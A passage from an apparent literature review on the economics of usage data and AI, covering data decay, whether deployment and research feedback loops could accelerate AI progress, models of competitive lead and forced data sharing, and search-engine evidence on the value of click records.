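Here ρ is the persistence of the thing being forecast and σ² is the variance of the random change in each period. If ρ is 1 and σ² is 0.1, a firm with a precision of 1 loses 9% of its knowledge per period, and a firm with a precision of 10 loses 50%. The better-informed firm loses a larger share because the same random change adds proportionally more error to its more accurate forecasts. Old data alone can never give this firm a precision above 10 for the next period, however much it has stored, because even with perfect knowledge of the current period it would not know the next random change.

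The rate of decay therefore rises as knowledge grows, whereas the minimal model keeps it constant. The rate also depends on what the firm wants to predict. Farboodi and Veldkamp expect data about something stable, such as consumers' tastes, to last much longer than data about orders in the stock market. Under accounting rules, firms write off data over three years, as they do software, or about 30% a year.

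Firms in the model can still have a period of increasing returns. When a firm has little data, each improvement in its forecasts makes production more profitable, so it produces more and collects more data. Under certain conditions, its growth follows an S-shape, slow at first, then fast, then slow again. A new firm may rationally sell at a loss during the first slow stretch, because its sales generate the data it will need later. For other parameter values, returns diminish from the start. Extrapolating from the fast middle stretch would be misleading, because a loop measured then would look as though it could keep speeding up.

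Better prediction can sustain long-run growth only if perfect knowledge of the next period would make infinite output possible and nothing about that period is truly random. Farboodi and Veldkamp consider both conditions implausible. Even a grocer who knew next week's demand exactly, and so wasted no milk, would still sell only as much as people drink.

Farboodi and Veldkamp make an exception for research and development. If data help a firm choose its innovations, and each successful innovation permanently improves its product, a constant stock of data can produce a new improvement every year. In the minimal model, data then keep raising *A*. A log of rejected code suggestions mostly helps a model predict what programmers will accept, and the accuracy of those predictions has an upper limit. But if the log leads a researcher to a better training method, that improvement remains after the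 log has gone out of date. The exception applies only if data from ordinary transactions can lead to such discoveries, as they point out.

A model of forecasting may also not fit AI training. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) treats data for training AI as a separate case. A firm can copy a trained model at scale, and the paper assumes that training data never lose their value. If capital is fixed, automation in the paper's model is still slow in the long run, and the share of tasks done by people falls as a power of time, much as quality rose slowly in the minimal model without decay. If the economy can also keep investing in more capital, growth becomes explosive within a finite time, even with steeply diminishing returns to data. Data then make capital more productive at automated tasks and let it do new ones, while the extra output pays for more capital.

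So the explosion depends on investment and on data that stay useful. Data stay useful longer for some kinds of work than for others. A record of how to match an invoice to a bank statement may be useful for decades, but a record of correct code can mislead a model as soon as programmers rename a function.

### A threshold for pulling ahead

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, use a model of the flywheel that is close to the minimal model. In their equation, a firm's data stock grows by η times its usage and shrinks by μ times the existing stock. Here η is how efficiently the firm extracts training signal from interaction logs, and μ is the rate at which data decay as users' questions change. They conclude that a market tips when η/μ passes a critical value, about 1.5 in their simulation.

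Tipping here means that one firm pulls away from its rivals (the subject of the next section), which can happen without AI progress as a whole speeding up. In the simulation, four firms compete and one begins with 10% more data. That firm's advantage fades if η/μ is below the threshold, but above it the advantage grows until the firm has nearly the whole market. Zhang and Zhang assume throughout that the technological frontier advances at a constant rate, 10% a year in the baseline. They also chose the values of η/μ themselves, trying 0.5 to 2.5 and setting the baseline at 1.2 so that it would fall below the threshold. Nobody has measured η/μ for real firms.

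The threshold of 1.5 also fits poorly with the formula Zhang and Zhang derive. With their baseline values, a firm that is 1% more capable gets about 1.9% more usage, and 1% more data adds about 0.85% to the growth of its capability. Multiplying the two gives 1.6. The market tips if this number, times a factor for extraction and decay, exceeds a stabilising force of 0.6. If that factor is η/μ, as in their proof, the threshold should be about 0.4. The formula as printed also multiplies η/μ by the ratio of usage to data. When the stock of data is steady, new data replace decayed data, so the whole factor equals 1 whatever the values of η and μ. Their numbers therefore don't support their claim that the simulation and the formula match closely.

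Their idea that better extraction can tip a market may still be right, for instance if a firm needs a minimum amount of data before its product is usable. But the minimal model gives a reason to doubt that extraction and decay alone decide whether a market tips. They set how much data each firm ends up with, while the exponents determine whether a small difference grows.

### Is the loop strong enough to accelerate AI progress?

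*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) addresses acceleration most directly. It represents AI progress as a network in which each arrow has an elasticity, and the strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it. If the loops are strong enough, progress speeds up without any growth in outside inputs, which the paper calls self-sustaining acceleration.

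One of their loops is the deployment feedback loop in economic form. More capable AI raises output, more output yields more data, and the data make AI more capable. Output can mean that of the whole economy or one company's revenue. The loop's strength is the elasticity of output with respect to capability times the elasticity of capability with respect to data. These play the same roles as *e* and *b*. They assume that 1% more output brings in 1% more new data. This assumption ignores repetition, treating a dollar earned from a thousand new kinds of task as equal to a dollar earned from doing the same task a thousand times.

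They do not estimate the elasticity of capability with respect to data, and hardly any public figures exist on what AI companies spend on data. Their calibration uses three quantities and covers only the loop in which AI helps with AI research. It leaves out the economic loops, partly because they expect those loops to be slower.

The first is the return to research. Cunningham and colleagues take an estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, so a given capability needs a third as much training computation. They assume that research inputs also triple each year, which makes the return 1. The second is how much capability rises as algorithms become more efficient, measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. They put this at 6.5, so doubling the effective computing power adds about 4.5 points. The third is how much research effort rises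 with each point on the index. They have almost no direct evidence for this, so they work out how large it would need to be for the loop to speed itself up. The three must multiply to more than 1, and 1 / 6.5 is about 0.15, so each point would have to add more than about 15% to research effort.

For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues use Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers have since reported being four times as productive with Claude. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, and reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain. They think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so they judge the current loop too weak.

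The conclusion is sensitive to the return to research. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate that puts efficiency gains from the whole training process at tenfold a year, not threefold. If research inputs still only tripled, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would drop to about 7% per point. The 9% gain they found would then be enough for the loop to speed itself up. If the engineers were only twice as productive, the gain would be about 4% per point, which is too small under either estimate. Cunningham and colleagues also expect each point to help research more as models improve, so they don't rule out acceleration in the near future.

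In their model, the strengths of the research and economic loops add up, so use could help cause an acceleration that it couldn't cause alone. On their figures, the research loop has a strength of about 0.6. Adding the 0.2 that the minimal model assumes for the data loop would bring the total to 0.8, still below 1. Computing power bought with revenue would add more, but nobody has a good estimate of how much. The conclusion that AI research does not yet sustain its own acceleration therefore leaves open whether research and deployment together might.

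Real-world use might also matter most for the capabilities that research by AI does least to improve. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as optimising algorithms, from the broad ones that matter for most economic work. An AI may get much better at narrow tasks while lacking the data to improve at broad ones. A company could then make very fast progress on its research code and still need years of records from insurers and hospitals.

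### What could raise or lower the exponents

In all these models, a few numbers summarise the strength of the loop, but in practice those numbers change with the work people do.

Usage may respond more strongly to quality when tasks are longer, because small improvements in each step add up. Suppose a model makes a mistake in 1% of steps, and any mistake ruins the task. Doubling the data cuts this to 0.93%. For a one-step task, success rises from 99% to 99.07%, which users would probably not notice. For a 200-step task, it rises from 13% to 15%, a relative gain of about 15%. But a long task may also yield only one clear outcome after hours of work, and the developer has to work out which of the 200 steps caused a failure.

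New kinds of task supply data the developer doesn't already have, and those data may also improve AI's performance on other tasks. In the model of Farboodi and colleagues, such spillovers can spread automation through the whole economy, as long as a chain of related tasks connects every pair of tasks. Without spillovers, if tasks substitute easily enough for one another, investment goes to the tasks that already have the most data. Those tasks then gain still more data, while people keep doing the rest. The loop can therefore be strong in coding but weak in surgery.

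Quality may also matter most near a threshold. An accountant who has to check every line of a model's work may save no time, then start using it all day once the checks become unnecessary. Zhang and Zhang account for this by assuming increasing economic returns to capability, even though prediction errors fall more and more slowly. Near such a threshold, *e* might be very high for a while, then drop once most accountants have adopted the model. Cunningham and colleagues call a temporary acceleration a growth spurt, and expect one when AI speeds up only some parts of its own development.

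Better extraction usually gives a one-off gain, as in the example of doubling *s*. It strengthens the loop only if each better model also extracts more from the next batch of logs, for instance by recognising complaints that an older model missed. If the share extracted rises in proportion to quality, the exponent in the minimal model goes from 0.2 to 0.3, which is a real improvement but still leaves the loop far from running away.

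Repetition weakens the loop. The ten-thousandth request for a polite email declining a meeting teaches a model almost nothing. If the amount of new information grows only as the square root of usage, the exponent falls from 0.2 to 0.1. Peng and colleagues found that the same amount of data produced a better reward model when it came from more distinct users, which suggests that variety matters as well as volume.

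Ageing data lower the level at which the loop settles. In the minimal model, doubling the decay rate cuts the steady stock of data by a factor of 2.4 and quality by about 8%. Improving the model also makes a developer's older logs less useful, so a developer that releases a better model every month may need fresh on-policy data every month, however large its archive.

### Growth that would have happened anyway

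A company's data may grow quickly even if its loop is weak. People hear about the product from colleagues, an employer buys licences for the whole office, or a phone maker installs it by default. In the minimal model, *N* includes these influences. They bring in data that improve the model, but the improvement did not cause the adoption.

Suppose *N* rises tenfold for such reasons. With *b* = 0.1 and *e* = 2, the steady data stock rises about 18-fold and quality rises by about 33%. If better quality attracted no extra use, the stock would still rise tenfold and quality would rise by 26%. Most of the growth would therefore have happened without quality's effect on usage, even though a chart of the company's users, data and quality would show all three climbing together, as they would with a powerful flywheel.

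In a simulation by Zhang and Zhang, each 1% cut in price raises the number of tokens customers use by about 1.4%, largely because customers design agents that take more steps per job. The developer's logs grow as a result, but part of that growth is longer records of the same jobs, so the useful data probably grow less than the token count.

The loop also amplifies improvements that don't come from users by about a quarter. If better chips and algorithms raise *A* by 10%, more people use the model, their data improve it a little further, and quality eventually rises by about 12.7%. User data account for about 2.7 percentage points of that rise, so a company that credited users with all of it would overstate their contribution nearly fivefold.

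To separate these effects, a developer would have to measure the links one at a time. It could estimate *b* by training copies of a model on random fractions of its usage data and comparing their mistakes. It could estimate *e* by giving a better version to randomly chosen customers and measuring how much more they use it than the others do. Randomising whole firms or cities would be better than randomising individuals, because satisfied users tell their colleagues. The developer would also need to keep some customers on the old, worse version for months, because people take time to change how they work.

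## When does more usage data give one firm a lasting lead?

The first firm to improve its AI model with usage data can keep an advantage even after more data stops helping much. Suppose a company has had customers for years, and its model has learned nearly all it can from their usage. A newcomer with no users to learn from can sell below cost until its product catches up. Whether this pays off depends on how much it loses and how much it can earn afterwards.

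Hagiu and Wright (2023) model this contest in *Data‐enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage*. The formulas and results below come from the paper's 2020 working version.

### What the newcomer has to spend

An incumbent and an entrant with equal costs per customer compete over infinitely many periods. In each period, both set a price, and all customers buy whichever product is worth more to them after subtracting its price. A product's worth consists of a stand-alone value, which it would have even if the firm had never learned from users, and a learning value, which rises with the number of periods in which the firm has sold, up to a ceiling.

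Suppose the learning value is 0 for a firm with no past customers, 6 after one period of sales, and 8, the maximum, after two. The incumbent is at 8 and the entrant at 0. Money next period is worth 0.9 times as much as the same money now, so the discount factor, δ, is 0.9.

If the entrant's product has a stand-alone advantage of 1, perhaps because of a better design, it is worth 7 less than the incumbent's today. With the incumbent selling at cost, the entrant must sell at 7 below cost to win the customers. One period later its learning value is 6, so it is behind by 1 and loses 1 per customer. From then on it is ahead by 1 and can charge 1 above cost for ever. Per customer, the whole plan is worth

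−7 − 0.9 × 1 + 0.9² × 1 / (1 − 0.9) = −7 − 0.9 + 8.1 = 0.2.

So the entrant takes the market and still makes a slight profit. The incumbent could keep its customers for one more period by selling at a loss, but the entrant would repeat its offer in the next period, so the incumbent would gain nothing from the loss.

Hagiu and Wright derive the smallest stand-alone advantage with which the entrant wins. Their formula is equivalent to

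cutoff = (1 − δ) × (*L*ᵢ − *L*ₑ),

where *L*ᵢ is the discounted total of the incumbent's learning value if it sold in every period from now on, and *L*ₑ is the same total for the entrant. Here *L*ᵢ is 8 / 0.1 = 80, and *L*ₑ is 0 + 0.9 × 6 + 0.81 × 80 = 70.2. The cutoff is 0.1 × 9.8 = 0.98. The entrant is behind by 8 today but needs an advantage of only about 1, because the gap closes within two periods and the advantage lasts.

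With a discount factor of 0.5, the cutoff rises to 4.5. A low discount factor can mean that investors are impatient or that each round of learning takes a long time. A discount factor of 0.9 for a one-month period is equivalent to about 0.5 for a period of six or seven months. A lender that waits years to see who repays is therefore better protected by its data than a code editor that learns from a key press, provided the data are still useful after so long.

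How much the entrant can eventually learn also matters. If a better algorithm gives it a learning curve of 0, 6, 10, then *L*ₑ is 86.4, more than the incumbent's 80, so the entrant wins without a stand-alone advantage even though it starts with no data. At a discount factor of 0.5, it would still need a stand-alone advantage of 4, because the extra learning comes late and is heavily discounted.

In this model, the firm that would create more total value, counting what it would learn later, always wins every customer and keeps them. Customers may gain little, because the winner only has to match what the loser could offer. As the winner learns more, it can raise its price by the value of the improvement, and the loser has less and less reason to sell at a loss to compete.

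The calculation assumes that both firms know both learning curves exactly. Real investors would have to fund losses of 7.9 for a return of 8.1 without knowing whether the entrant's ceiling was 8 or 7. If it were 7, the plan would lose money. So real incumbents are probably safer than the cutoff suggests, at least against entrants with only a small advantage.

### What makes the learning curve protect a leader

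The height of the curve determines how much an advantage in data can matter. In *Is knowledge power?* (2021), a less technical article, Hagiu and Wright give the example of a smart television that records what its owner watches. Even extensive recordings don't protect the manufacturer from competitors, because people choose televisions mainly for the picture and screen size. By contrast, Hagiu and Wright think TikTok's recommendations are probably the main reason for its success.

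Whether a lead lasts also depends on how the product's value grows with more data. A smart thermostat learns its owner's habits quickly, which helps explain why Nest, which made the first one, soon faced strong competitors. Driver-assistance systems may also reach 90% accuracy after a moderate amount of driving, but the last few points are worth the most because the remaining errors can kill people. Value can therefore keep rising after accuracy gains have slowed, and the model's results depend on value.

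A shortcut available to both firms can favor either the incumbent or the entrant. Suppose a product is worthless until it has enough data and is then worth 8. The incumbent is two periods from having enough data, and the entrant is four. At δ = 0.9, the cutoff is 8 × (0.9² − 0.9⁴), or about 1.2. If a new training method brings both firms one period closer, the cutoff rises to about 1.4 because the incumbent's advantage begins sooner. Once both products are improving with use, a method that shortens the rest of the learning curve helps the entrant, because the incumbent spends less time at top quality before the entrant catches up.

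Rivals may also get the same improvement without the data. A competitor can look at a redesigned menu and copy it, but it cannot see how a call centre decides which employee should take which call. (For AI models, a rival can also train on the outputs, which raises separate questions.)

### Pooled learning and personal learning

The results so far are for across-user learning, in which each user's data improve the product for everyone. Hagiu and Wright find that if learning is within-user instead, as with the thermostat, the cutoff stays the same but the incumbent's profit changes.

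This example returns to the original learning curve, with equal stand-alone values and a discount factor of 0.9. Under across-user learning, if only one customer switches to the entrant, she gets a product with a learning value of 0. Usage by one customer among millions barely improves that product, so it would be just as poor next period. The incumbent can therefore charge 8 above cost in every period, which has a present value of 80 per customer.

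Under within-user learning, the customer teaches the entrant everything it needs to serve her. If she switched and stayed, she would get a learning value of 0, then 6, then 8 from then on, worth 70.2 in total if the entrant sold at cost. The incumbent offers her 80, so it can charge her at most the difference, 9.8, over the whole relationship. Hagiu and Wright assume that firms know each customer's history and can set individual prices, and that customers look ahead. If she compared only today's products, the incumbent could charge her as much as under across-user learning.

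Within-user learning also makes it harder for customers to switch to a rival as the product adapts to them. Only data pooled across users attract new customers, so Hagiu and Wright consider a lead built on both kinds of learning the easiest to defend.

Hagiu applies this to language models customised for one company, such as ChatGPT Enterprise, where what the model learns does not reach the general version. He asks how easily such a company could switch to Anthropic's Claude. A rule letting it take its data along might help, but someone would have to decide whether the rule covered only what employees typed or also the records the provider had created about their use.

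### When users must guess what others will choose

In the basic across-user model, a customer can leave freely next period, so she only needs to compare today's offers. She doesn't have to guess where others will go, as people do when they join a social network.

If a product improves while people are using it, customers have to guess what other customers will choose. Suppose the first period's customers already benefit from what the entrant learns from them, so that its product is worth 6 more if everybody joins. The entrant then needs an advantage of only 0.2 if customers expect one another to settle on whichever choice is best for them all, but 0.98 if they expect everybody to stay with the incumbent whenever that is a plausible outcome. Expectations also matter when people buy a product once and use it for years, because later buyers will affect how much it improves.

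Combining the two kinds of learning also forces users to guess, even when the product is free and both firms start with no data. Suppose pooled learning adds 8 once everybody has used a product for a period, and personal learning adds 3 once a particular user has done so. If everybody expects the others to choose the established name, a user who prefers its rival has two options:

- She can leave for good, and miss the pooled improvement of 8.
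- She can try the rival for one period and then join the others, but her personal learning will start one period late.

The rival must make the cheaper option worthwhile. Its product needs to be better by 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, although any advantage would be enough with sensible coordination. The problem would disappear if either kind of learning had no value. Hagiu and Wright conclude that Google probably benefits from real network effects in search, even though people can try Bing for free.

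*Data-enabled learning* (2021), a paper written for policymakers, argues that customers rarely understand how other people's use improves a product, so they mostly compare what is on offer today. It argues that regulators should therefore worry less about data than about ordinary network effects.

### Why forced data sharing can hurt customers

If data protect a leading firm, a government could make that firm share its data. This would help an entrant catch up and should push prices down. But an entrant that expects to get the data for free has less reason to attract customers with below-cost prices, which benefit those customers.

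The table uses the original numbers to show the discounted total benefit per customer if the incumbent must hand over its data at the end of the first period. The baseline is what customers would get if the incumbent's product had no learning value and they bought it at cost.

| Entrant's stand-alone advantage | Without sharing | With sharing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 32 | 72.5 |
| 1 | 80 | 73 |
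| 4 | 80 | 76 |
| 8 | 80 | 80 |

With an advantage of 1 and no sharing, the entrant sells at a loss from the start, and customers get a benefit of 8 in every period. With sharing, the entrant will get the data next period anyway, so it doesn't sell at a loss. The incumbent then keeps every customer for one period and charges 7 above cost, so customers lose 7.

With an advantage of 0.5, the entrant never wins without sharing, but its willingness to sell below cost still keeps the incumbent's price down. Sharing removes this pressure for one period and then brings much stronger competition, so customers gain.

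For this example, Hagiu and Wright's formula implies that sharing hurts customers if the entrant's advantage is between about 0.91 and 8. This range is wide, but the possible loss is never much more than 7, while the possible gain is 72. In most of the range, the entrant would have won even without the shared data. This is therefore a good reason not to force sharing with a strong challenger, but a weak reason to refuse it to rivals that are far behind. Even when customers lose, the total value to customers and firms does not fall, because the entrant gets the data without having to learn everything again.

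Under within-user learning, the harmful range begins at 0.2, because firms already compete harder for each customer. In both cases, the harm occurs because people anticipate the rule. A government can surprise an industry this way only once, but customers would only gain from a rule that nobody expected.

Privacy rules can have a similar side effect. If a rule lets users withhold more data from every firm, a leader that has finished learning loses nothing, while the entrant learns more slowly. A rule that applied only to the leader might have the opposite effect.

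### Why the leader pulls away in another model

Prüfer and Schottmüller (2021), in *Competing with Big Data*, reach a much gloomier conclusion. In their model, two firms take turns investing in quality, and the firm with more users can improve its product more cheaply. Raising quality by *x* costs

γ*x*² / 2 + α*x*(1 − *D*),

where *D* is the firm's share of users in the previous period, α measures how much user data matter, and γ how quickly bigger improvements become harder. If α is 0.5, the second term is 0.1*x* for a firm with 80% of users and 0.4*x* for one with 20%. The leader therefore improves more, gains users, and finds the next improvement cheaper still.

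Almost any initial difference in quality eventually tips the market. The two firms split the users as long as the quality gap is between −1 and 1. With α and γ both at 0.5 and 20 periods to go, one firm takes the whole market at some point unless the gap starts within a band less than 0.035 wide.

The smaller firm stops investing because it knows that the leader could offset any improvement at lower cost. The leader then has little reason to invest either, so usage data give it a lasting lead while the product hardly improves. The leader still collects everyone's data, but the data mainly serve to deter potential competitors.

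Hagiu and Wright also end up with one firm serving everybody, so the two pairs agree about concentration. They disagree about whether the firm that starts ahead must win, and two assumptions explain most of that disagreement.

In Prüfer and Schottmüller's model, users pay nothing and firms earn money from advertising or something similar, so an entrant can't make up for a worse product by charging less. Hagiu and Wright show that if both products had to be free in their across-user model, customers would compare only current quality, and the entrant in the example would need an advantage of 8 instead of 0.98.

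The other is whether learning runs out. Prüfer and Schottmüller set no upper limit on quality, and they acknowledge that with a limit the follower could catch up. Hagiu and Wright also allow for learning without a ceiling, but how long a lead lasts depends on whether the learning curve flattens. If every period of sales added the same amount, an incumbent that was 8 ahead would stay 8 ahead as long as both kept learning. The cutoff would then be 8 at any discount factor, and subsidies would not help.

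Either free products or learning that never slows can be enough to protect a leading firm. On prices, paid AI assistants seem closer to the case Hagiu and Wright describe, because a developer that is behind can offer cheap subscriptions while it catches up. Whether learning slows depends on whether users keep bringing new kinds of task.

Prüfer and Schottmüller are more favourable to data sharing. Sharing gives both firms the same costs, which removes the cause of tipping, and they find that it doesn't reduce the leader's incentive to innovate. The overall effect on welfare is ambiguous, though they expect it to be positive when user data matter a great deal.

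They also describe a domino effect, in which a firm uses data from one market to dominate a connected one. This depends on the data being useful in the second market. Hagiu and Wright quote the founder of x.ai, whose AI agent arranged meetings by email, on whether Google's vast archives threatened him. He said Google had no relevant data, because its archives contained no conversations between an agent and a person about when to meet.

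### When the learner does not own the model

In both models, one firm owns the product, serves the customers and learns from them. AI companies often divide these jobs. *Contracting, Pricing, and Data Collection Under the AI Flywheel Effect* models a firm that hires a specialist to build its algorithm. This creates a two-period moral hazard problem, in which the firm can't directly check how hard the specialist works and must design payments that make the effort worthwhile. A large stock of usage data may therefore be worth less to a firm that can't use it to improve its product without outside help.

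Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, distinguish the developer of a general model from the "deployer" that adapts it for users. Cursor, for example, is a deployer that builds its editor on models from several developers. The quality of the underlying model is fixed, but the deployer gets better at adapting that particular model with use, such as by learning where it fails and how to test it. This lowers the deployer's future costs only if it stays with the same model, which gives the developer a lead even though the developer itself has learned nothing.

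The developer chooses a fee and a degree of openness, which includes documentation, tools and sometimes the weights. Openness makes adaptation cheaper today, but some of it also helps the deployer adopt a rival's model later. In the basic version, the deployer stays if

*k* × *Q* ≥ openness,

where *Q* is how much it adapted and used the model in the first period, and *k* is how much it learned from each unit of use.

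When *k* is low, the developer gains too little from keeping the deployer to justify the effort. It chooses full openness, charges a high fee and lets the deployer leave, a strategy Xu and colleagues call Harvest. At a somewhat higher *k*, it chooses Defend, keeping the high fee but restricting openness. When *k* is higher still, it chooses Dominate, with a low fee that encourages so much use that the deployer stays despite greater openness. Stronger learning can therefore make a developer first less open and then more open.

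An "openness trap" can arise if a government sees a developer choosing Dominate and requires full openness. The deployer would then leave no matter how low the fee was, so the developer goes back to charging a high one. With *k* at 0.26 and the other values taken from one of Xu and colleagues' illustrations, openness rises only from 1.41 to 1.5, while first-period adaptation falls from 5.4 to 3.1. Second-period adaptation rises from 13.6 to 14.1, too little to offset the loss, so total welfare falls by about 3%. At a *k* of 0.25, the same rule would raise welfare. The trap can also disappear if the deployer can take its experience to another model.

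The openness trap and the harm from data sharing have the same cause. In both, a firm sells at a low price now because it expects the resulting experience to be valuable later, and a rule that makes the experience less valuable ends the discount. Prüfer and Schottmüller's model has no such discount because users already pay nothing. Anyone judging a sharing rule in a real market would therefore want to know how much money firms are losing to attract users, and whether they would stop taking those losses under the rule.

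## What have search engines and online shops shown about the value of usage data?

Making a leading firm share its usage data can help rivals only if the data would improve their products. Search engines are useful for studying how large that improvement would be because they have learned from clicks for more than twenty years and their records are simple. Someone types a query, sees a ranked list of links and clicks one. Researchers usually measure quality by the click-through rate, which in most of these studies is the share of searches in which the user clicks the top link. This measure is imperfect because someone who reads tomorrow's weather in the preview has no reason to click, and a misleading headline can attract clicks it doesn't deserve.

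### Does a query get better results as more people search for it?

Any search engine can answer a common query like "facebook.com", so common queries would have better results than rare ones even if no engine learned from clicks. To control for this, researchers follow the same query from its first appearance.

*Scale Effects in Web Search* (He, Kannan and colleagues, 2017) examined records from two major search engines. For new queries that became moderately popular, with 1,000 to 2,000 clicks in a year, the quality of the rankings improved by about 2–3%. The engines learned faster when they had less data. This leaves open whether any serious newcomer could collect enough clicks to get most of the benefit.

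Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, had access to the internal logs of Bing, Microsoft's search engine. They took 43,991 search terms that Bing had no record of from the previous year and followed them for the next one. But the people who type a query also change over time. When news breaks, the first people to search want to read the story, while later ones may only want to check the date, so clicks can fall even as the ranking gets better. Allcott and colleagues therefore used only the changes in clicks that came from a change in the top link. Their estimate of the click-through rate after *n* searches is

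*a* + 0.0056 × (*n*^0.054 − 1) / 0.054,

where *a* is the rate for a new query. Because the exponent is so small, each doubling of the number of searches adds roughly half a percentage point, whether the query goes from 10 searches to 20 or from 1,000 to 2,000. Google has long argued that extra data soon stop helping much. On this curve they never stop helping, but each further half-point takes twice as many searches as the one before.

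On the Bing curve, going from 1 search to 5,000 adds 6.1 points. Allcott and colleagues read a gain of 3 to 5 points over the same range from a chart in Schäfer and Sapi's *Complementarities in learning from data*, which used Yahoo logs. Estimates from different engines and methods therefore agree fairly well. But the Bing curve is based only on new queries, few of which become very popular, so its upper end is partly an extrapolation.

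### Common and rare queries

A gain that averages a few points can vary widely between queries. Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues (2025), in *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality*, tested this especially cleanly by changing only the amount of data. They worked with Cliqz, a small German search engine designed to protect its users' privacy. In April 2020, Cliqz answered the same queries with the same algorithm and index of web pages, but with different amounts of its click records, from all of them down to 0.1%. Assessors then rated results for 493 queries on a seven-point scale, without knowing where the results came from.

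The table groups the queries by how often Cliqz's users had typed them in one week.

| Queries by popularity | Average searches in the week | Share of all searches | Benefit from more data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.2% | 72.1 | 11% | Little beyond 20% of Cliqz's data |
| Next 0.8% | 9.8 | 6% | Little beyond 20% |
| Next 4% | 3.2 | 10% | Little beyond 20% |
| Next 20% | 1.2 | 18% | Still rising at 100% |
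| Last 75% | 1.0 | 56% | Still rising at 100% |

For the common queries in the first three rows, the assessors rated Cliqz about as highly as Google, although Cliqz had far fewer users. For rare queries, Cliqz's ratings were much lower than for common ones, while Google's were only slightly lower. Since rare queries made up 74% of searches, they accounted for most of the overall gap between the two engines.

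The experiment may exaggerate the benefit for rare queries because of how Cliqz imitated having half the data. It halved the number of recorded clicks on each link and rounded down, so a link with 1,000 clicks kept 500, but a link with one click lost it. A real engine with half as many users would lose only about half of its one-click records. Klein and colleagues consider their results conservative because they didn't retrain the algorithm on the smaller data set, and because cutting every count in proportion leaves out the noise that a smaller sample would bring. It is unclear which of these errors is larger.

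The experiment shows that Cliqz would have been worse with less data, and that its results for rare queries were still improving even when all its data was used. It can't show whether Cliqz would have caught up with Google if it had received Google's records. Shortly afterwards, Cliqz announced that it was closing.

Whether a query is rare also depends on the size of the search engine. A query that Cliqz received once a week might reach Google many times a day. Allcott and colleagues found that 38.7% of Bing searches over a year were for queries made fewer than 100 times. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 74% at Cliqz, which covers one week, but a larger engine clearly has fewer queries for which it has almost no data.

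This helps explain why one team considers usage data crucial and the other finds it matters little. A small engine with a thousandth of a rival's searches is ten doublings behind, a difference of about 5 points on a typical query on the Bing curve. Bing has about an eighth of Google's share of desktop searches in the United States, so it is only three doublings behind. Allcott and colleagues estimate that access to Google's data would raise Bing's click-through rate from 23.5% to 24.8%, or one more click on the top link in every 77 searches.

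An experiment in China found an effect of similar relative size. Lei, Chen and Sen (2023) worked with a technology company that used data from a leading search engine to help suggest searches. When they cut off this access, the click-through rate on the suggestions fell by 4.6%, and heavy users were affected more. The company received the data through the search engine's programming interface, so the figure does not isolate the value of raw click records. The company's algorithm could also adapt to the loss, whereas Cliqz's stayed fixed.

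### More users or longer histories?

A search engine can collect more data by attracting more people or by recording each person for longer. Schäfer, Sapi and Lorincz (2018), in *The Effect of Big Data on Recommendation Quality*, found that results improve with more past searches, and that personal information greatly speeds up learning. Schäfer and Sapi (2020), in *Learning from Data and Network Effects*, examined how having more users and having longer histories for each user work together. They used Yahoo logs covering 32 days in the summer of 2010, with about 80 million searches for 67,000 different queries by 29 million users. They counted a search as successful if the user's last click was on the top unpaid link, so a search failed if the user opened that link, came back and chose another.

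They found that a query's results improved faster with repetition when the engine had longer histories of the people searching. Suppose one person searching for "jaguar" has been reading about zoos and another about used cars. An engine with these histories can learn from each click which link was good and for what kind of person, whereas an engine without them can learn only which link is more popular. A rival with just as many users but shorter histories would therefore learn more slowly.

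This evidence is weaker than evidence from an experiment because frequent searchers may type different queries from everyone else, and the results for those queries may improve faster for other reasons. The logs also identify users by browser cookies, so one person with two computers counts as two users with shorter histories.

Chiou and Tucker, in *Search Engines and Data Retention* (2017), found less evidence that long histories help. They studied a policy change that shortened how long search engines kept information about individual users, and found no sign that the results got worse. Old records may have been almost useless because people's interests and the pages they want change. The engines may also have had plenty of information left after the deletion, or the effect may have been too small to detect. Schäfer and Sapi point out that their own data were more precise and allowed a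 finer measure of quality. The result concerns the age of records about individuals, so it doesn't show that an engine would do equally well with fewer users or with no click counts at all.

In *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance* (2019), Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues tested what improves Amazon's forecasts of how much of each product it will sell. Forecasts became more accurate as Amazon observed a product for longer, with diminishing returns, but observing more products in the same category made no noticeable difference. One possible reason is that a second winter of sales shows whether demand for a heater peaks every year, while sales of a hundred other heaters over the first winter may mostly repeat the same pattern.

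The Amazon study tested the effect of having more products, not more shoppers, and it measured the accuracy of forecasts, not whether better forecasts took customers from other shops. Its result is therefore too narrow to count against data advantages in general, though it is sometimes cited that way. In search, He and colleagues did find some indication that data on one query help with others. Pooling probably helps when some records carry information about others, which depends on the task.

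### Would better results win users?

The feedback loop continues only if people notice the improvement and use the product more. Allcott and colleagues tested this with 2,354 desktop users in the United States, 96% of whom did most of their searches on Google. When the researchers made Google users choose a search engine, only 1.2% switched to Bing. They offered another group $10 to use Bing for two weeks, and 58% of the Google users in that group accepted. When those who accepted were later free to choose, 33% stayed with Bing. Many had evidently underestimated Bing, though some may have just got used to it.

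A browser extension reversed the order of Bing's unpaid results for some of the people who accepted, putting the best links at the bottom. These participants rated the results as less relevant, but Bing's share among them fell by only 3.4 percentage points. The standard error was 2.9 points, so the true drop could be zero or as much as 9 points. Even at the high end of that range, many participants kept using Bing when its results became noticeably worse.

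Allcott and colleagues then simulated what would happen if Google had to share its search and click data with Bing. Google's market share stayed at 88.9%. If users were fully attentive, knew how good both engines were and could switch without effort, Bing's share would rise from 11% to 24% without Google's data, and sharing the data would add less than half a percentage point. The researchers also let the quality of results depend on the number of users, so that any policy that moved users to Bing would improve its results and attract more users. This feedback increased the policies' effects on market shares by only about 1%. In the earlier minimal model, which used assumed numbers, the loop added about a quarter to improvements from other sources.

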